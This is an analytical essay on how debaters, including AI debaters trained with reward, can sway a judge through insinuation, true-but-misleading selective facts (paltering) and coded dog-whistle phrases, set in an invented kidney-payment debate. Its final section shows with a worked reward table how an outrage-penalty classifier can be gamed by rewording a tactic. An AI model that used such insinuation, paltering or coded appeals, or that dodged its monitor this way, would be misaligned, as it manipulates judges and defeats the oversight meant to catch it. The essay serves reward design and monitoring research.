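The ethics-board line contains an explicit claim, so the other side can ask which boards have refused. A debater can also leave the damaging claim unstated and let the judge infer it. In the kidney debate, the debater against payment might say, "My opponent has not said who would be selling." The sentence may well be true, and it contains no anger, but a judge may still think the supporter is hiding something shameful.

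### How hearers work out what a speaker means

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) used the term implicature for what a speaker communicates without stating it. In his first example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but the hearer will probably gather that the speaker thinks him capable of stealing.

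Grice explained this with a cooperative principle, under which people expect one another to say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (the maxims of quantity) and be relevant (the maxim of relation). They should also avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, and be clear, brief and orderly. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a thought the speaker might have that would make it fit. The comment about prison is irrelevant unless the speaker doubts the friend's honesty, and the speaker knows that the hearer can work this out.

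A speaker can usually cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. "He hasn't been to prison yet, and I don't mean he would ever steal" is odd but consistent. "Only a monster would put a price on a human body, and I don't mean that such people are bad" is contradictory, because "monster" here includes condemnation in its meaning. Annotators could test a speech by adding a clause that withdraws the suspected message. If the speech is still consistent, the debater implied the message rather than stating it.

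Grice also argued that an implicature generally survives rewording, because it depends more on what the speaker says and the situation than on the exact words. "The other side's speech does not identify the sellers" raises the same suspicion as the original line. A debater who switched to milder vocabulary to avoid a penalty would therefore lose very little of the insinuation.

### From a missing detail to an accusation

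Applied to the line about the sellers, Grice's account gives roughly these steps:

1. The judge takes in the literal statement, which is that the supporter's speech did not identify the sellers.
2. Taken literally, the remark seems trivial. The supporter has not said which hospitals would operate either, and nobody complains about that.
3. The judge assumes that the debater had a reason to pick this omission. The remark becomes relevant if the identity of the sellers would damage the case for payment.
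4. The judge knows that people who are short of money have the most reason to sell a kidney, and concludes that the sellers would be poor.
5. The judge asks why the supporter left this out. A debater who wants to win would leave out a damaging fact on purpose.
6. The debater who made the remark knows that the judge can follow these steps, and has done nothing to stop it. The judge concludes that the debater means, "My opponent knows that the poor would be selling their organs and is concealing it."

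The judge can then easily come to think that anyone who sides with the supporter is helping to exploit the poor. This inference requires only ordinary background knowledge, whereas only part of a dog whistle's audience receives the extra message.

The fifth step is the weakest, because the supporter may have run out of room. Grice's account allows for this uncertainty. When several explanations would make a remark fit, the speaker implies that one or another of them is true, and the list may be open-ended. The debater doesn't have to say whether the supporter is careless, ignorant or dishonest, so each judge can settle on the charge that seems most plausible.

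Grice's theory predicts inferences that people don't make, and this is one of its well-known problems that matter for debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", from which people usually infer that not all athletes do. The same reasoning would show that the speaker denies that *several* athletes smoke, which hardly anyone infers. The derivation looks convincing mainly because we already know the answer. So a designer could not find insinuations by mechanically applying the maxims to a transcript, and someone would have to ask readers what they had inferred.

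The other problem is the assumption that speakers cooperate. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, argued that accounts of indirect speech need supplementing because people in conversation often have conflicting goals, as debaters certainly do. But implicature doesn't seem to require real cooperation. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was not in the bank, although he has no wish to help the prosecutor.

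A judge who distrusts both debaters might discount an insinuation for this reason. But distrust could also make the insinuation stronger, because a judge who remembers that the supporter is trying to win has more reason, at the fifth step, to think the omission was deliberate.

### Why the debater can deny it

An insinuation is a damaging implicature that the speaker can deny having meant. *Just saying, just kidding*, by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, describes how such denials work. The speaker says something literally harmless to convey a risky unstated message and, when challenged, claims to have been "just saying" the harmless part. One of Camp's examples is a 1926 newspaper report about bank robbers in Detroit who stopped a cashier in the street, asked about his children, and added that it would be a pity if anything happened to the family.

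A denial can work even when everyone present knows what the speaker meant. Camp explains that the hearer relies on assumptions about the situation that are obvious to the participants but hard to prove to anyone else. To deny the meaning, the speaker needs only a second set of assumptions under which the words would have been reasonable and innocent. In *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, Fus-Holmedal (2025) discusses a driver who asks a police officer whether they can take care of the ticket on the spot. If the officer objects to the bribe, the driver can claim to have meant paying the fine by card.

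The debater in the kidney debate can say, "I only meant that the proposal lacks an eligibility rule," which is a better excuse than the driver's. A payment scheme ought to have such a rule, and pointing out that it is missing is fair criticism. Another debater could use the same nine words to make only that point.

Philosophers disagree about how much insinuation protects a speaker. Fricker (2012), in *Stating and Insinuating*, argues that a speaker takes full responsibility for the truth of a message only by stating it. Camp thinks speakers are also answerable for an insinuation when every reasonable interpretation of their words includes the objectionable message. If the debater had said, "My opponent has, for obvious reasons, not said who would be selling," an innocent reading would be much harder to find. *Insinuation is committing* (2022) describes the same division in the wider literature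 over whether insinuators are committed to what they insinuate.

The philosopher Sam Berstler argues in *Non-Epistemic Deniability* that a social rule can protect a speaker even when everyone knows what she meant. Berstler is replying to Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, who hold that a denial leaves hearers without knowledge of what the speaker intended, so they are not entitled to act on it. In some groups, people must be courteous in what they say openly but may be as hostile as they like by implication. For example, a professor tells a colleague, "Of course, you wouldn't like this job candidate," and everyone at the meeting understands that she thinks the colleague is narrow-minded. If he replied that he was hurt by the insult, he would be the one breaking the rule.

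An outrage penalty could have a similar effect on a debate. It penalizes open accusations but not implied ones, so a debater who responds openly to an insult loses more reward than the one who implied it. The comparison is only an analogy, since the penalty works through reward rather than social disapproval.

Deniability matters in debate because it affects whether the other side can prove the insinuation was made and whether the classifier detects it. This holds even if each judge starts afresh, so that a language model has no reputation to protect. Monaco, in *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, argues that a speaker can insinuate something without intending to use the deniability. On that view, a debater could insinuate simply because training had rewarded such sentences, with no plan to deny anything afterwards.

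Fus-Holmedal adds that deniability can protect the audience as well as the speaker. A politician's supporters can accept a coded message and tell themselves, and others, that they accepted only its innocent meaning. A debate judge could vote against payment because the debater defending it seemed dishonest, then attribute the verdict to gaps in the proposal. Someone checking the judge's written reasons would find nothing wrong with them.

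A classifier that scores one speech at a time also lacks the context that can reveal an insinuation. Camp discusses the former FBI director James Comey's testimony to the US Senate that President Trump had told him in private that he hoped Comey could let the Flynn matter go. Senator James Risch relied on the wording alone, as such a classifier must, and pointed out that it was not an order. Comey agreed about the words but said he had taken them as a direction because he was alone with the president and had formed a view of the man and the subject.

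### True statements that mislead

Selective emphasis relies on the same expectations. If a debater reports three results of a trial, a judge who assumes the debater is giving the information the question requires will take those three to be representative, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any serious problem.

Writers can also leave gaps that they want readers to notice. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher wants the reader to notice what is missing and conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. Someone who practises selective emphasis hopes the reader won't notice the omission. Grice counts this as quietly violating a maxim and says it is liable to mislead. The line about the sellers works like the reference letter, except that the debater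 points to a gap in somebody else's speech.

Psychologists have studied paltering, a practice closely related to selective emphasis in which a speaker says true things to leave a false impression. It differs from keeping quiet because the speaker actively offers information. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers said that paltering has the same effect as lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested this in negotiations.

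In the most informative of their experiments, 80 students each tried to sell an imaginary property to a buyer who was really working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer ran a residential firm, but not that the buyer was planning a commercial project. The researchers prompted the sellers to ask directly about commercial plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, giving answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

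| Buyer's answer | Sellers who realised the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) | Honesty rating once sellers knew the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

None of the differences between paltering and lying was statistically significant, although with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest one. The sellers had asked the right question, but the palterers answered it with facts about the past, which the sellers took to apply to the future. Until they learned the truth, the sellers trusted the palterers about as much as the honest buyers.

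A second experiment used 98 pairs of participants who negotiated by online chat, with no actors. When the researchers told buyers to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly believed the land was for housing, compared with 38% when buyers were told to be honest. A fifth of the buyers in the honest group paltered anyway. The financial benefit was less clear here. Palterers who reached a deal made $1.6 million more, but their negotiations broke down more often (15% against 2%). When failed negotiations are included, the two groups earned about the same.

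People also seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 people a choice between telling a buyer the truth about a faulty used car and misleading the buyer. 71% chose to mislead when the option was a palter and 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and the palter 60%. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% admitted lying that often.

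The survey data warrant more caution than the experimental data. One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page where her collaborators record who handled the data. On it, three of the other four co-authors say that she helped collect the survey data but none of the experimental data, and the fourth does not know.

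These results challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a palter contains no lie to refute. But the sellers had no one to point out the palter, while a debate includes an opponent with a strong incentive to bring up the buyer's actual plans. Negotiators also risk their reputations. In the face-to-face experiment, sellers were much less interested in dealing with the palterers again after opening an envelope containing the truth. In a debate on a moral question, the truth may never be revealed this way, and a debater who meets a new judge each time has no relationship to lose.

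### Six facts about a kidney scheme

Suppose that a country has tried paying kidney donors for a year, and that both debaters know six true facts about the trial. (The country and the numbers are invented.) Each side cites the three that suit it:

| The supporter's facts | The facts against payment |
|---|---|
| Paid donors gave 300 kidneys. | Unpaid donations fell by 100. |
| No paid donor died. | Twelve paid donors had serious complications. |
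| 270 of the 300 said they would do it again. | 210 of the 300 came from the poorest fifth of households. |

A judge who hears only the supporter's facts will picture 300 extra transplants, a safe operation and contented donors. One who hears only the facts against payment will picture a scheme that discourages generosity, injures people and depends on poverty. All six facts together show that the country gained 200 kidneys, and that 4% of paid donors had serious complications but none died. The judge also needs both sets to work out that at least 180 of the 210 donors from the poorest households, or 86%, would do it again, since only 30 paid donors would not. A judge could still hold that a state should not tempt poor people to sell their kidneys, but would know what that objection has to outweigh.

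A debater can honestly cite only three of six facts, because the judge will hear from both sides. The selection becomes misleading when the debater uses it to invite a conclusion that the other three facts would overturn. For example, "Paid donors gave 300 kidneys" is fair evidence that people will donate if the state pays them. But if the question is how many more patients received a kidney, a supporter of payment who gives that answer is paltering, or misleading with a true statement, because they know that unpaid donations fell by 100 and the increase was only 200. An opponent of payment palters in the same way by answering that question with only the fall in unpaid donations.

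A speech can mention the inconvenient fact and still be unfair. The supporter could say, "Some of the paid donors came from poor households." This is true, but listeners normally take "some" to mean "not most", and 70% of them did.

People seem to judge true but misleading statements more harshly when they are made in answer to a direct question. In the last of the experiments by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined that they had misled a buyer about a car's engine with true statements. They rated their own conduct as less ethical when the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems (2.74 out of 7) than when they had volunteered the information (3.41). A designer could similarly let debaters choose their evidence freely until someone asks a specific question, which they must then answer.

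American perjury law is more permissive. Berstler describes the case of Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully answered that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention that he had had one too. Since the Supreme Court ruled on the case in 1973, it has been more or less legal for witnesses to imply falsehoods in this way. Much of the responsibility for catching such omissions therefore falls on the questioner. A debate judge who only reads the transcript cannot ask questions, so the other debater has to catch them.

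### The opponent's difficulty

An omitted fact is usually easy to supply. If the supporter cites 300 kidneys, the other debater can reply, "Unpaid donations fell by 100, so the gain was 200." This reply takes one sentence and accuses nobody. But the debater must know the fact and have both the space and a turn left to state it. A supporter who speaks last can omit facts without being corrected, and one who omits a dozen may leave the other side too little space to restore them all.

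"My opponent has not said who would be selling" is more awkward to answer. The supporter can respond to the literal complaint by describing who would be eligible. This is often the best reply, and it may be enough for a judge who took the remark at face value. But it doesn't address the suggestion of concealment, and some judges may think the supporter gave the details only after being caught.

The supporter could object to the insinuation by saying, "My opponent is implying that I want to exploit the poor and hide it. That is a smear." Camp points out the risks of this reply. The supporter has now put the accusation into words, so the opponent can answer, "You said it, not me." Even a successful objection confirms that the accusation was a natural thing to think of. Berstler notes that people who call out obvious insinuations sometimes get a reputation for being crass or aggressive.

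An outrage penalty may put the supporter at a further disadvantage. The supporter's reply blames someone, and "smear" sounds contemptuous, so an outrage classifier may well flag it. Suppose the reply scores 0.6, a plain statement of the eligibility rule scores 0.1, and the penalty weight is 0.2. Objecting then loses the supporter 0.10 more reward than the plain reply would, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points over the plain reply. The original insinuation might score 0.05 and lose its author 0.01.

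This last argument is reasoning, not a finding, and the scores are invented. A good classifier might give a low score to a calmer objection, such as "That remark suggests I am concealing something, and I am not." But if its labels overestimate outrage, as observers did in the Twitter survey, the calmer objection might also score high. The scores don't measure how far any of these replies would change a judge's mind.

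The supporter might do better to ask, "Is my opponent claiming that I have hidden who would sell?" This question gives an outrage classifier little to detect. Because an implicature can be cancelled, the opponent must now either state the accusation, which the supporter can then answer with evidence, or withdraw it in front of the judge. If the opponent evades the question, the judge can at least see that. But the question is only useful if the rules give the opponent another turn and require a reply.

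## Dog whistles

A dog whistle is wording that carries an extra message to part of an audience, or has an extra effect on it, while seeming innocuous to the rest. For example, an opponent of payments for kidneys could ask the judge to respect "the dignity of the person". Many judges would hear a general plea to treat people well, but a Catholic judge may know the phrase from the Church's teaching on medicine and conclude that the debater shares their faith.

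Secular philosophers also appeal to dignity, so the phrase may just be a sincere argument. Its wording is the same whether or not it is a dog whistle, which makes dog whistles hard to study and penalise.

### Overt and covert, intentional and unintentional

The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, traces the political use of "dog whistle" to a 1988 *Washington Post* article by Richard Morin about opinion polls. Small changes to a poll question produced very different answers, as if respondents had heard something the researchers had not. Journalists later applied the term mainly to deliberate manipulation by politicians.

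Saul sorts dog whistles by whether the people they affect recognise the message (overt) or not (covert), and by whether the speaker intends the effect.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Overt** | President George W. Bush used a phrase from a hymn in a 2003 speech. | A candidate copies a rival's coded phrase without knowing the code. |
| **Covert** | A group supporting George H. W. Bush ran the Willie Horton advertisement in 1988. | Journalists replayed the Horton advertisement in news reports. |

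Bush said there was "wonder-working power", a phrase from a hymn, in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary speechwriting, while evangelical Christians recognised a reference to the power of Christ. They could also conclude from his use of their language that he was one of them.

Saul imagines a politician copying a rival's coded phrase. American opponents of abortion often cite *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no Black person could be a US citizen, as a terrible ruling that had to be overturned. A left-wing candidate who hears a rival condemn the decision might condemn it too, for fear of seeming to defend slavery. Some voters would then wrongly conclude that this candidate opposes abortion.

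The Horton advertisement attacked Michael Dukakis, Bush's opponent and the governor of Massachusetts, over a programme that let prisoners out on temporary leave. It described how Horton, a prisoner, had attacked a couple while on leave, and it showed his photograph. Horton was Black, but the advertisement never mentioned race. A Republican group outside the Bush campaign released it, and at first it aired only briefly in a small area. Journalists then showed it repeatedly in reports on crime and negative campaigning, and Saul believes many of them did not realise they were spreading a racial appeal.

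Torices (2021) points out in *Understanding dogwhistles politics* that the same words can be overt for one listener and covert for another. One judge might recognise "the dignity of the person" as religious language, while another might not notice it but still begin to think about the kidney question as they would in church.

### How the extra message gets across

The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that a dog whistle's extra message has become part of the word's conventional meaning. In his view, if news reports keep pairing the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the word comes to convey that Black people are lazy. It then conveys this whenever anyone uses it, and listeners absorb the message without treating it as a claim they could dispute.

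Saul replies with the example of a Black speaker who tells a left-wing Black audience that her mother was on welfare while she earned the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. Here "welfare" hardly suggests laziness. Torices adds that speakers cannot plausibly deny a conventional meaning. Someone who says "she is a politician, but she is honest" can't plausibly deny suggesting a contrast between the two. But when Newt Gingrich called Barack Obama a "food stamp president" during the 2012 campaign, he could say he had meant nothing about race.

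On Justin Khoo's account, words need no hidden meaning, because listeners supply the message from what they already believe. The inference has three parts, shown here with the kidney example:

1. The debater says that payment violates the dignity of the person.
2. The judge already believes that whatever violates the dignity of the person is against God's law.
3. The judge concludes that payment is against God's law.

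A judge without the belief in step 2 would stop at step 1. This explains why only some listeners react, but it doesn't easily explain why the exact words matter. Khoo acknowledges that "inner city" stirs up racial prejudice in some Americans, while a longer description of the same districts does not. If the reaction depended only on beliefs about the places, both phrases should have the same effect.

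Robert Henderson and Elin McCready treat a dog whistle as a signal of who the speaker is. According to *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), all listeners receive the literal message, but insiders also recognise the speaker's identity and use it to interpret the words. Sometimes the signal conveys only identity, and a judge who shares the speaker's faith trusts them more. In other cases it also changes the message, and the judge takes "dignity" in the sense their church gives it.

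Saul and Torices think that covert dog whistles often communicate no particular message, and instead lead people to apply attitudes they already hold to a question those attitudes might not otherwise have affected. Torices thinks this happens because people have met a phrase so often alongside certain images or ideas that it brings them to mind. That association explains why a paraphrase can fail where the original phrase works. Rappuoli (2023), in *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles*, accepts the distinction between overt and covert dog whistles but finds Saul's explanation of it unsatisfactory, and tries to explain the distinction using Khoo's theory instead.

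Annotators can test for an insinuation by adding a clause that withdraws it, but Torices argues that this does not work for covert dog whistles. Adding "I didn't mean to imply anything about African Americans" to a remark about food stamps would baffle a listener who had not consciously thought of race. Rewording the remark is a better test, because an insinuation usually remains, while a dog whistle that depends on association should lose much of its effect.

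### A speaker that may have no intentions

A language model that writes "the dignity of the person" may not intend to signal anything. On Stanley's account, this lack of intent makes no difference, because the words convey the message whoever produces them. It makes little difference on Khoo's account, because the judge draws the inference.

The identity account applies less easily to a model. A model belongs to no church, and a judge who knows that someone assigned it a side has little reason to treat its vocabulary as evidence of faith. The phrase should then lose its force as a signal, but it may not, because people may respond to familiar religious language out of habit even when they know no believer wrote it.

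Saul defines an unintentional dog whistle as an unwitting use of words that has the same effect as a deliberate one. This category fits AI models best, because a model trained on human writing will repeat phrases to which other people have attached associations, much as the journalists repeated the Horton advertisement.

She also mentions a suggestion that sports commentators' use of "crafty" marks a player as white, although nobody planned it. Reward could also produce unplanned dog whistles. If speeches containing a certain phrase win slightly more often with some judges, training will make the phrase more common, even if the designer doesn't know why it works and the model has no representation of the reason.

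### One judge instead of a crowd

Politicians use dog whistles to win support from one group without losing it from another that wants to hear something different. Torices cites research by Bethany Albertson, which found that both open and coded religious appeals persuaded people who shared the speaker's religion. Open appeals did not persuade outsiders at all, but coded appeals persuaded them as well as a speech with no religious content did.

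Coded language can help a debater even though a debate has only one judge, because the debater often won't know which kind of judge it has. In training, it meets many judges, or a model that predicts the verdicts of many people. If it knew that the judge was devout, it could appeal to religion openly.

Suppose that a fifth of judges are devout, and that the phrase "the dignity of the person" raises the debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points with them and has no effect on the rest. The average gain is 4 points. An open appeal to God's law might also gain 20 points with devout judges but lose 10 with everyone else, for an average loss of 4. In this invented example, reward could favour the coded phrase even though each debate has a single judge.

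The judge reads the speech, but the outrage classifier also scores it, and the designer may check the transcript. An open statement that God will punish anyone who sells a kidney would probably raise the outrage score, while the phrase about dignity would not. So a debater could have a reason to use coded language even with a judge who would welcome the open statement.

Covert dog whistles do not need a second audience. A judge may sincerely believe that religion should not decide the question and still let it do so after reading the phrase, provided the judge does not notice the influence.

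Robert Goodin and Michael Saward, whom Saul discusses, argue that a party that wins an election by dog whistling different policies to different voters can't claim that the public voted for any of those policies. Similarly, if a panel of judges rejects kidney payments, some may have been thinking of poor donors and others of their own faith, so the designer would know the verdict but not which argument led to it.

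### Do coded appeals work, and does naming them help?

The best-known evidence comes from Tali Mendelberg's *The Race Card* (2001), a study of the Horton advertisement and similar appeals. Mendelberg argues that since the 1960s most white Americans have not wanted to think of themselves as racist, so they reject openly racist appeals. Many still hold attitudes that psychologists call racial resentment, such as the belief that Black people would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. A coded appeal can draw on these attitudes without voters noticing.

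Dukakis led in the polls before the advertisement appeared, and his support fell while it was running. Late in the campaign, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Most commentators doubted the charge but discussed it widely, and Dukakis began to recover. Saul concedes that the polls alone do not show that the advertisement caused any of this. Many other things happen in a presidential campaign, and Dukakis still lost.

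In Mendelberg's survey data, exposure to the advertisement strengthened the link between racial resentment and voting, so that resentful voters became more likely to favour Bush. It did not make people more resentful. The link began to weaken after Jackson's criticism. Similarly, in her experiments, resentment was clearly related to people's policy preferences after they saw an implicitly racial advertisement, but not after they saw an explicit one.

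Mendelsohn and colleagues found that members of the US Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in speeches in 1988 were very conservative on average, but those who mentioned him soon afterwards were more liberal. This fits the idea that the name had stopped working as a code. However, the analysis only matched words, so it can't distinguish people making the coded appeal from people criticising it.

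Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (2005) asked people whether they would rather see money spent on new prisons or on antipoverty programmes to prevent crime. Half of the participants read about locking up "violent criminals" and the other half about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes were related to the answers only when the question included "inner city". With that wording, racial conservatives were more likely to favour prisons and racial liberals more likely to oppose them.

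This experiment is good evidence that two words can change what people base a decision on. It did not test whether a dog whistle becomes less effective once somebody points it out. Saul notes that some of the liberals may have recognised "inner city" as code and reacted against it, in which case the phrase was covert for one group and overt for the other.

A third study suggests a way to answer a dog whistle without naming it. Valentino, Hutchings and White (2002) made several versions of a campaign advertisement that attacked wasteful government spending. Racial resentment influenced people's choice of candidate more after they saw the advertisement, even when its pictures had nothing to do with race. The comparison group watched a non-political advertisement, so part of this effect may come from seeing any party message. When the pictures contradicted the stereotype, for example by showing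 a Black family as the script praised hard-working Americans, racial attitudes no longer influenced the vote.

In the kidney debate, the supporter might similarly speak of "the dignity of the person who is waiting for a transplant". This would attach the phrase to the other side of the argument without accusing anyone. No experiment has tested this tactic, and pictures in a television advertisement may work differently from words in a transcript.

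Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that exposing a coded appeal makes it ineffective. Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, ran two randomised experiments with more than 6,300 people. Participants tended to reject explicit racial appeals, as Mendelberg's theory predicts, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at making people rely on racial resentment when they formed an opinion.

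*The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming* (Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, 2018) reports four nationally representative survey experiments in which racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on people's views, whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many participants recognised the hostile content and were not angered by it. Saul had first thought that voters would reject a racial dog whistle they could recognise, but by the time her chapter appeared, after Donald Trump's election, she was no longer convinced.

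Naming a dog whistle may weaken its effect only when listeners disapprove of being influenced that way, which would reconcile these results. In 1988 many voters disapproved, or at least wanted to think they did, and by 2018 fewer may have. The size and quality of the later experiments count in their favour, so a designer should not assume an opponent can neutralise a dog whistle by pointing it out.

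Religious appeals are an even harder case. If the supporter says, "My opponent is appealing to your faith," a judge who wants to decide on neutral grounds may set the phrase aside, but a judge who considers faith a good reason has nothing to correct and may resent the remark. The supporter also risks being criticized as Jackson was when critics accused him of "playing the race card".

### How well software reads coded language

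An outrage penalty will miss a dog whistle if the classifier detects only the innocent meaning. The main past test of this used Google's Perspective API, a toxicity filter that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates, each with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles to make 7,665 sentences. The filter rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic on average than those with ordinary group names or slurs, although the rest of the sentence was just as hateful.

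Surprisingly, sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the filter did not recognise some slurs as referring to groups of people. Its scores therefore seem to have depended heavily on familiar identity words. An outrage classifier might do better on this test because it detects anger and blame, which many hateful sentences express whichever term they use for the group. It would find less of either in a calm sentence about dignity.

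The same study tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could explain the hidden meanings of dog whistles from a glossary of 340. Its answers contained the hidden meaning in only 8.5% of cases when the prompt just asked what a term meant, but in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and said that the term had a secret meaning. The increase shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it unless the prompt asks for it. GPT-3 did much better on the vocabulary of mainstream politics than on internet slang.

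Recognising a known dog whistle in a real text is hard because most such terms also have innocent uses. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) assembled 16,550 examples and concluded that the language models of the time were still unreliable at this task. Finding new dog whistles is harder. *Making FETCH! Happen*, a later study, tested the best existing systems on three collections of social media posts, and they did not achieve meaningful results. The study's own method, which combines a language model with a searchable database, did better.

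*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the private vocabulary of two extremist forums, one white supremacist and one misogynist. Experts had judged whether each word would make them more likely to think its user belonged to the community, which is close to Henderson and McCready's idea of an identity signal. The best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 score of 64.4% on the white supremacist forum and 80.0% on the misogynist one, where members build many new words from the same few parts.

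The model defined these words much more accurately when it had context. For words from the misogynist forum, experts marked 44.7% of the model's definitions correct when it was given only the word, and 90.3% when it was also given full instructions and ten posts that used the word. This is encouraging for a designer who can collect many speeches by the same debater.

Studies from 2026 report better results with newer models, but they test a broader range of coded language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) examines Chinese restaurant and shop reviews that disguise complaints, mostly by substituting words that sound alike. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected coded reviews with F1 scores between .74 and .78. Two much smaller models scored .56 and .46.

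*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test. Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. The researchers then asked three models to find it, first with a basic prompt and then with one that described eleven ways of hiding a meaning. They also tried the longer prompt on 800 of the Chinese reviews.

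| Model | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt | Accuracy, Chinese reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 62.9% |

All three models did better on the English posts than a program that always answered "no coded language", which would have been right 55.2% of the time, so they learned something from the text. Finding the exact words that carried the hidden meaning was harder, with F1 scores of .65 to .69. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

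Detection rates varied widely with the type of code. With the longer prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of the posts that used a formal cipher, 76% of those that talked around a subject, and 71%, its lowest rate, of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. Dog whistles are more like the last two types than like ciphers, because a phrase such as "the dignity of the person" is ordinary English and doesn't look strange the way a cipher does.

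False alarms could also be a serious problem. Coded language made up nearly half of the English test posts, but Wan and colleagues found it in only 19 of 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews. If 10 in 1,000 debate speeches contained a dog whistle, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 8 speeches correctly and 99 by mistake. Training might make dog whistles far more common, which would improve this ratio, but a designer could not know that in advance.

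None of these studies used debate speeches, and better reading might not be enough to identify dog whistles in them. The annotators could usually tell whether a misspelled word or an emoji hid another meaning by working out what it stood for, but whether a phrase like "the dignity of the person" does so depends partly on who is judging. Hurwitz and Peffley's method would suit this problem. Researchers could show judges the same speech with and without the phrase, then test whether the judges' religious beliefs predict the verdict better when the phrase is included.

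## Why a penalty can change the wording and keep the tactic

An outrage penalty lowers the reward for the "monster" line, so the debater needs something else to say. It could argue from the risks to donors, as the designer hopes, or it could switch to the ethics-board line, the remark about unnamed sellers or an appeal to "the dignity of the person". Switching to one of these other lines is substitution, which means replacing a penalised form of a tactic with an unpenalised form that has the same function.

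The argument that training favours substitution has five premises:

1. Treating an option as unthinkable sways the judge.
2. Calm wording keeps much of that effect.
3. The classifier gives calm wording a lower score.
4. Training finds such wording.
5. Nothing else in the reward punishes it.

If all five premises are true, a debater gets more reward by rewording the tactic than by giving it up. Training reinforces any wording that gets more reward, whatever the reason, so the argument doesn't assume that the model wants to evade the classifier. But the argument needs all five premises, and there are serious objections to each.

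### A worked example

Suppose a debater opposing kidney payments can give four kinds of speech. The win probabilities and outrage scores below are invented. The other columns show the average reward under R = W − λc for four values of the penalty weight λ, with the best choice in bold.

| Kind of speech | Win probability | Outrage score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
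| Open outrage | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.52 | −0.20 | −3.80 |
| Clinical unthinkability | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.66 | **0.63** | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Insinuation | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 | **0.57** | 0.37 |
| Argument on the merits | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 | **0.38** |

Dividing the difference in win probability between two kinds of speech by the difference in their outrage scores gives the value of λ at which the debater should switch:

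- from open outrage to clinical unthinkability at 0.04 / 0.75, or about 0.053
- from clinical unthinkability to insinuation at 0.04 / 0.10, or 0.4
- from insinuation to argument on the merits at 0.04 / 0.01, or 4

A designer who compared only open outrage with argument on the merits would get 0.12 / 0.86, or about 0.14, and might choose λ = 0.2 to be safe. That penalty would work if the debater had only those two options, but with all four, the debater switches to clinical unthinkability and the average outrage score falls from 0.90 to 0.15. A designer who checked only the score would see this as a great success.

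Raising λ above 4 is not a practical solution. The penalty for a speech with an outrage score of 0.25 would then be larger than the reward for winning. The choice between insinuation and argument on the merits would also depend on a 0.01 difference in outrage score, far too small for a real classifier to measure reliably. The classifier built from tweets, for example, was wrong about a quarter of the time.

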